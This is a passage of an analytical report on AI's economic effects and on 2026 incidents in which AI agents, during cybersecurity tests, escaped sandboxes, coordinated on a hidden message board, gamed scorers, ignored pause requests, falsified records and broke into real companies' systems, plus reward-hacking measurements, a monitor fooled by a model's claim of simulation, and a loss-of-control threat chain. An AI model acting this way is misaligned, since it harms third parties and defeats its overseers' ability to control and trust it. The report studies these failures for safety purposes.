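These findings are all snapshots, mostly of tools that programmers have since replaced. The best longer-term record comes from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a target of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the product.

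*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the email.

It is harder to say how much of this increase AI caused. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and the gain reached about 46% as use accumulated. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everybody at once. It might reflect better models or something unrelated, so the effect of AI lies between a factor of about 1.5 and 2.09. AI use was also not assigned at random. The heaviest users roughly tripled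 their output and the lightest gained nothing, but productive people may simply use AI more.

People don't seem to have responded to the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, even though such a target encourages it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows the extra code was worth having.

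The gain was 44% in newer parts of the codebase and 12% in older parts, where it could have been due to chance. This difference may explain why METR's programmers, who worked on mature projects, got so little from AI in 2025. The company also had many new projects and put no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

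Human review did not keep up with the growth in code. By the end of the period, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, and the total had tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled the gap, covering 84% of pull requests by the end. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which rules out a sudden collapse in quality. This is weaker evidence against a slow decline, because a fault that nobody looks for can stay in a program for years.

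### From code to finished software

A merged pull request is only one step toward a release that users can install. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through to release. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier. Apparent non-users from the same year would have been an unreliable comparison because many were probably using AI privately.

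The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
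| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer told MIT Sloan he had heard that people can now do a day's work in minutes. The first row of the table makes this believable, and the last row explains why everyone else has noticed so little change.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by weak links: people still have to do some of the steps, and those steps hold back the rest. Suppose a small firm has one programmer who writes code and one colleague who reviews, tests and releases it. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. The estimate here is 0.25, which is low, and means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing review. With equal weight on the two inputs, for simplicity, the standard formula gives:

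releases = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Code, review and releases all start at 1. AI then raises the programmer's output to 2.8, the figure for commits in the table, while the reviewer works as before. The cube of 2.8 is about 22, so the first term falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. The second term stays at 0.5, and releases rise to about 1.24. The firm has 180% more code but only 24% more releases. Even if AI wrote unlimited code, the first term would fall to zero and releases would reach only 1.26. Making the reviewer 10% faster would do more, raising releases from 1.24 to 1.36.

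A firm in this position has good reason to speed up review, and the obvious way is to give that work to AI too. He and his colleagues watched a company do this within months. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to remain in control of AI partly because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be good business. They also warned that people who have to approve every action tend to start approving them automatically. At the company that gave review to AI, a typical reviewer gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before.

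Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including those run by Apple and Google. More new apps appeared from mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any. More of the new apps had almost no users. These apps may be bad, or people may need longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could provide some of the benefit.

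### Users, profits and what customers pay

Outside software, many people use AI at work, but far fewer use it every day. In August 2026, Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. *AI Use at Work Rises*, Kemp's report for Gallup, put those figures at 45% and 10% a year earlier. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, from the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), described people as taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable" and called the process boring.

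That view seems right about the pattern but a little hasty about the speed. Less than four years after ChatGPT came out, one employee in six uses an AI product daily, which is slower adoption than AI executives promised but faster than factory electrification.

AI has changed businesses' profits even less than their habits. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey's report *The state of AI in 2026*. Nearly nine in ten said their organizations regularly used AI somewhere, and 80% said it had made them personally more productive. Only 37% said it had contributed anything to operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. About 6% said it contributed at least 5% of operating profit and called its impact significant.

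These are opinions, many of them from executives, and McKinsey earns money by helping companies adopt AI. Both facts should bias the answers upward, which makes the flat 37% more believable. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* similarly finds that employees see benefits mostly in individual tasks rather than across whole workplaces.

AI has also led to fewer job cuts than businesses expected. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% in 2026 said it had. The share expecting cuts in the coming year is now 39%.

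Anthropic, which sells AI models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in November. Over the same year, the share of companies reporting any profit from AI did not change.

Both figures can be true, since customers pay before they know what they will gain. At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7, so the cost of AI per pull request went up more than tenfold. This may still be a bargain, since $856 a month is small compared with a programmer's salary. But anyone who looked only at Anthropic's sales might have assumed that the benefit had also grown twentyfold.

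About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI, although most expected to invest more. Anthropic's quarterly growth also slowed, from 144% in one quarter to 47% in the next. However, 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations had decided against buying a piece of software because they could build it themselves with AI. This would save them money but reduce software vendors' sales.

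Anthropic's losses don't measure customers' gains either. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second, and blamed the loss mostly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mainly from an accounting charge on convertible notes and has little to do with whether Claude is useful. A company can sell something valuable below cost, with its investors subsidizing its customers. The revenue does show demand. Many businesses, including ones that can measure their own output, have looked at these tools and decided to buy more.

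### What critics and the authors said next

The business record up to late 2026 therefore supports the first half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case fairly well. Most of their critics attack the second half, the claim that slow adoption will keep AI under control. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies. An epidemic also starts gradually, and early case numbers are a poor guide to whether it will stay small.

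theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually be able to do everything that people can do. If it can, then it can also do the reviewing, managing and supervising that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to occupy human workers. The blogger even suggests a method: pay people to record themselves doing the job, then train on the recordings. This goes to the heart of the weak-link model. In the worked example, releases stop at 1.26 only because a person has to do the review. Take the person out and the ceiling goes too.

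Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of what holds AI back has nothing to do with its ability. A drug trial takes years no matter how clever its designer is. Organizations rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, and people have to agree to change how they work. The disagreement is then partly about where progress happens. *Lab vs. Life* compares their essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think that progress depends on feedback from real users. If a laboratory can make most of the progress toward superintelligence alone, slow change in hospitals and factories would do little to delay it.

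This is why AI's growing share of AI research matters so much to the argument, and the authors' position on it has shifted. In 2025 they wrote that their thesis would survive self-improving AI. In July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory result would suddenly put everybody out of work. But this conditional claim is weaker than the 2025 one, and several leading companies are trying to achieve recursive self-improvement.

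In November, Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani to announce STABL, a nonprofit research organization. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to measure how close it is. They think most tests are misleading because they use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI has improved very fast on those tasks. In their own first test, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. They also call resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks, the most neglected defense against AI risks.

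In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. This prediction can be checked sooner, and it has narrowly held so far. On questions from May to August 2026 at Metaculus, a forecasting website, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson treated this as a statistical tie in his December report on the contest. In spring 2025, the professionals had been 20 points ahead.

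### Why modest gains do not make AI safe

AI has added little to profits, which is some evidence, though not proof, that it can't be very dangerous. A technology that leaves most companies' profits unchanged is not about to make most workers redundant, and the record counts against predictions that it would do so by 2026. An agent that needs constant correction in an ordinary office would also struggle to carry out a long secret plan.

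The inference fails for most other dangers because it compares an average with an extreme. Gallup's 16% and McKinsey's 37% describe typical workers and firms, many of them using AI to edit emails. A catastrophe would depend on what the most capable model can do when used by the person or process that gets the most out of it. Even within the one software company, the average combined heavy users who tripled their output with light users who gained nothing.

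Businesses also need more reliable systems than attackers do. A payroll system that works once in a hundred attempts is worthless, but someone trying to break into a network can ignore failures that use few resources and go unnoticed. With a 1% chance of success each time, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that errors slow adoption, but this happens because the adopter bears the consequences, as Waymo does when its car hits someone. When a ransomware gang's software misfires, the damage mostly falls on the victim, so the gang has little reason to wait for a reliable product. It also has no regulator to satisfy.

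The Knight First Amendment Institute essay qualifies its argument more carefully than many people who cite it. It leaves military AI out of its analysis. It accepts that one company could become so large that an accident there would bring down civilization, and that regulators could act too late if adoption suddenly sped up. It calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero, though it might also turn out to be well above zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later observations settled the question.

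They place the main protection against both misuse and misalignment outside the models, in better email filters, hardened infrastructure and programs that search for software flaws so that owners can fix them first. Google has already used language models to find bugs in open-source software. They argue that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the advantage toward them, because they can search their own systems before an attacker does.

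But organizations also have to adopt defenses. If hospitals and haulage firms take years to change how they work, they will also take years to install the filters and fix the flaws. Slow adoption is supposed to give society more time to prepare, but it also delays these defenses. After the 2021 attack, Ireland's health service spread the cost of its security improvements over seven years, even though it had more reason to hurry than most organizations.

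## AI that can hack, and agents that attacked real systems, April to September 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. It is the first of the Mythos line and a general-purpose model, like the ones businesses buy for programming. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

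Anthropic wanted to give defenders the head start that Narayanan and Kapoor had described, because it expected other developers, including careless ones, to have similar models soon.

### A head start for defenders

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Vendors soon called the occasion the "Mythos moment".

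Anthropic described flaws in three pieces of software, which their maintainers have since fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

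These examples are easy to believe because the flaws were repaired. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic fingerprint of its notes. Attackers can't learn anything from the fingerprint while the flaw is open, but outsiders can use it later to confirm that Anthropic had the details in April.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity, or around 200 per partner, and that the company was bringing in about 150 more organizations. Somebody has to write a fix for each flaw, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. Finding flaws is now faster than fixing them, just as the programmer was faster than the reviewer in the earlier example of the small software firm. The count comes from Anthropic and its partners, and it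 doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

The US government also imposed export controls in June and later eased them. Anthropic relaxed its own restrictions in October, when it opened three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals. All three include Mythos 5.1, a later model in the line.

### What the British government measured

Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing its model as extraordinary. The best early check on its claims came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, which ran two kinds of test.

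In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack combines many, so AISI also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps from the first look around to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial machinery.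 It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with the machinery.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had been given access. AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended one. That limit is fair, but many real networks resemble these test networks, as the Irish health service's case shows.

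The scores were also still rising when attempts reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At the prices Anthropic set for Glasswing participants, an attempt that used all 100 million would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of reading and writing. Since three in ten attempts succeeded, each takeover would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, which a ransomware gang could afford.

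### How long the lead lasted

Within about a month AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, and it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anthropic therefore still led its main rival in mid-May.

By July, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI had an unreleased model with dangerous hacking skills that could find unknown flaws and break into a real company's servers. Nobody has published scores for both models on the same cyber range, so it's unclear whether they are equally capable.

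AISI's ranges then had to get harder. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports results on the most demanding one, which requires novel attacks on a hardened corporate network. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already running in July, failed all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra passed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed all 12. This improvement took a few months, and it makes the doubt AISI expressed in April about better-defended systems much harder to rely on.

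### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In AISI's tests, people told the model to attack and gave it access to the target. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a company without being told to.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a software weakness to obtain a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, and OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have no known solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have, because the company wanted to measure their full ability.

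Agents stuck on the hardest tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service that their sandboxes could reach. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on the whole test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later investigated the agents' behavior.

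Some agents had reached the internet and read the published description of ExploitGym, and they concluded that the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. Agents then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not raise their scores.

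*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They divided up the work, and some called the group a "swarm". They also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. A few refused to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated on the grounds that its task did not cover real companies. When a fellow agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as authorization and carried on, although no person had authorized anything. An agent's caution offers little protection if any other agent can persuade it to continue.

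The goal was to pass an exam, but some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This resembles a prediction in the theoretical papers behind the 2023 pause letter, which was based on the argument that more power helps with almost any goal.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one and obtained some private data. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, also copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents also gained full administrator access to one of its own research clusters, though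 the company found no effect on customer data.

Hugging Face noticed first, partly thanks to its own AI, and went public on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events a day later. It could have known much sooner, because one OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet during training in late May. When agent activity knocked out the internal service in early July, the people who repaired it did not know what those signs meant. They accidentally wiped the message board, and the tests resumed.

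OpenAI blames the incident on four habits: cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents taking on goals from one another. Cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and training had rewarded some of the cheating. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company believes the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some training. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

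METR and Redwood found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, but the ones the investigators saw were trials that were easy to spot. The investigators took no payment and worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, using about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Their agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach or the planned remedies, so outsiders must mostly rely on OpenAI's own account of those points. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to ask for more details and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

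### Four break-ins by Claude

Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In September Anthropic added a fourth case.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises that the same outside partner had built. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, and nobody had specified which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that stop its released models from hacking.

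Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most people install software written in the programming language Python. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Along the way, it needed a phone number to open an account and looked for money to pay for one. It didn't find any money, but it found a free alternative. This is a considerable change from 2023, when GPT-4 was ineffective at gathering resources on its own.

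In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had the same name as a real company. The model recognized that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and attacked it in four runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into accounts belonging to unrelated organizations, then stopped when it realized they were real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by chance.

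In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. This happened in January 2026, the month Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. The lack of publicly reported incidents before July was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that none had happened, because nobody had looked properly.

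In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. But by September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, in that they were reckless and their reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let them continue.

The evidence for bias comes mainly from Mythos 5. Anthropic re-ran the model from different points in the incident and edited what it could see. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. This makes it hard to treat the incident as an honest mistake, though that phrase may not apply to a model.

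Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to the OpenAI case, because investigators there also inferred the agents' motives largely from the reasoning the agents wrote.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as these four. Each involved models working alone on the task they were given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. In a simulated replay, newer models still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning about a simulation. METR has since agreed to investigate all four cases, with access to Anthropic's staff and confidential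 information.

### Meta, Google and the British testers

Meta and Google confirmed that their models, like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also acknowledges an incident at AISI. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, again without the usual safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. Agents running on OpenAI's models also took unauthorized actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The AISI case weakens the explanation that misconfigured networks caused such behavior, because the model exceeded its authorization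 even though AISI had connected it intentionally.

Agents had behaved this way before July. In May, METR published a report on AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

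### How often agents cheat

Researchers call this kind of cheating *reward hacking*, which means that an agent gets a good score in a way its developers did not intend. Two organizations have measured how often it happens, because dramatic cases don't show how common it is.

AISI defined cheating as any action that broke a task's rules or went outside its limits to take a shortcut. Over 475 runs for each model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, GPT-5.5 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time, though AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules.

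The security start-up Gray Swan published a larger comparison in December 2026. It covers work more ordinary than hacking, in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

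| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models that anyone can download scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The margins of error are so wide that the true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for these public ones itself.

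GPT-6.2 Astra cheats least and also passed every test on AISI's hardest range, which suggests that a stronger model need not behave worse. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) don't establish progress within one line of models, because the first comes from AISI's hacking tasks and the second from Gray Swan's office-like tasks.

A low rate is also less reassuring when many agents run at once. At a rate of 0.8%, about ten of 1,200 agents would cheat, and OpenAI's trouble in July started with a single agent's message. Models may also behave better when they notice they are being tested.

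### Safeguards off, and not much damage

Eric Brandwine, a distinguished engineer at Amazon, told SC Media that the Hugging Face incident was "less about models 'going rogue'" than about the infrastructure and controls around them. He argued that an AI system will take any path to its objective, so the barriers have to sit outside its reasoning, where it cannot override them. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* similarly describes an agent that pursued its assigned objective much too far rather than rebelling.

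Considerable evidence supports this reading. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, people had told the models to hack something and had removed the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as planned. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. The known damage was modest, consisting of some stolen data, some deleted records and a lot of work for security staff.

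A misconfigured network explains Anthropic's incidents but not OpenAI's. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Mythos turned out to be good at finding such flaws, so the progress that helps defenders search their code also makes it harder to build a sandbox that agents can't escape.

OpenAI expects openly available models to reach comparable ability soon, and anyone who downloads one can run it without ChatGPT's safeguards. Even where safeguards cut the rate of incidents per agent a hundredfold, a company that runs a hundred times as many agents should expect the same number of incidents.

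The small amount of damage is the least reassuring of the three. The agents were trying to get a flag, and they took what looked useful for that. A model with the skills of GPT-6.2 Astra that behaved similarly could do more harm, particularly if its task led it to a more sensitive target than a website for AI developers. The outside researchers who studied the incident told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

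Brandwine still seems right about much of the remedy. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's story about a simulation, which is a good argument for barriers that don't depend on what a model writes. But his explanation, a control failure, accounts for how the agents got onto the internet but not for why so many of them then broke into other people's computers, or why a few declined.

### Companies, infrastructure and extinction

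The danger to companies is now clear. Agents have entered real firms' systems without anyone directing them to, and a model can take over a simulated corporate network, in some cases for less than the price of a family car. Criminals also misuse AI deliberately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers scams, fraud and other misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An attacker far less capable than Mythos could put a firm as fragile as KNP Logistics out of business.

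The evidence about infrastructure is less direct but still worrying. Hospitals, banks and power companies run many of the same operating systems, so one flaw can expose all of them at once, and they are slow to install fixes. None of the agents shut down a hospital or a power grid, but the abilities Mythos and Astra have shown in tests make such an attack easier to carry out. The ransomware attack on Ireland's health service is a fair guide to what one might look like. Recovery would be possible unless the attack were much larger and much longer than any so far.

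The events of 2026 support parts of the threat claim but fall far short of extinction. They provide good evidence that AI has a dangerous ability to hack, and that it can be misaligned in real systems as well as in laboratory scenarios. They provide only partial evidence that safeguards fail, since most of the relevant ones were off. They include no example of harm that reached everybody or that people could not undo. Breaking into a computer does not by itself kill anyone, and ending humanity would take further steps, such as getting a weapon or gaining control over things that people need to survive.

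The agents also coordinated poorly. They misread the rules of their test, disrupted one another's work and generated enough activity to knock out the service they depended on. OpenAI could still stop the runs and rebuild its systems once it understood what was happening. That took eleven days from the first message on the new board, during which the agents acted without effective supervision. Amodei's later forecast that AI might soon be able to seize the whole internet assumes that a future group of agents will be far more competent than this one and that nobody will stop it in time.

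## How AI could cause a catastrophe, and how likely experts think it is

Nothing in the break-ins of 2026 came close to ending humanity. People who argue that AI is an existential risk try to explain how it could go from incidents like these to a catastrophe on that scale. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes. In one, AI far more capable than people pursues its own goals and nobody can stop it. In the other, someone uses AI to help make a weapon of mass destruction, most worryingly a biological one.

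The argument for loss of control is a chain of claims, and each claim assumes the ones before it:

1. AI takes over much of the work of building better AI.
2. Progress speeds up until AI far outperforms people at planning, persuasion, hacking and nearly everything else.
3. The resulting system pursues something its developers did not intend.
4. It resists correction, because it can't reach its goal once people switch it off.
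5. People fail to stop it, and it kills everyone or leaves humanity permanently powerless.

Someone who rejects any one of these can reject the conclusion. The evidence also gets thinner further down the list.

### AI's share of the work on AI

The best evidence for the first claim comes from inside Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before. METR describes this as two years of benchmark progress in one year in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

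METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

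Faster progress does not show that AI caused it. METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used to train models as the explanation. Its staff guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, while other causes probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

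Anthropic's coding figures, such as the eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, are public but harder to interpret. Thomas Kwa of METR, in a personal post that some colleagues disagree with, asked what this rise implies about the speed of research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding would let them finish only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. AI may be speeding up the other work too, or people may be writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before. One reader replied that AI let people test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

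There are good reasons to doubt the doubling. It concerns tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, but research also involves deciding what is worth trying. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. The speed-up is also much easier to see when the data include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

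METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So AI was doing a growing share of the work, as the first claim requires, but people were still in charge.

### How the speed-up could compound

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if it really has doubled the pace (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

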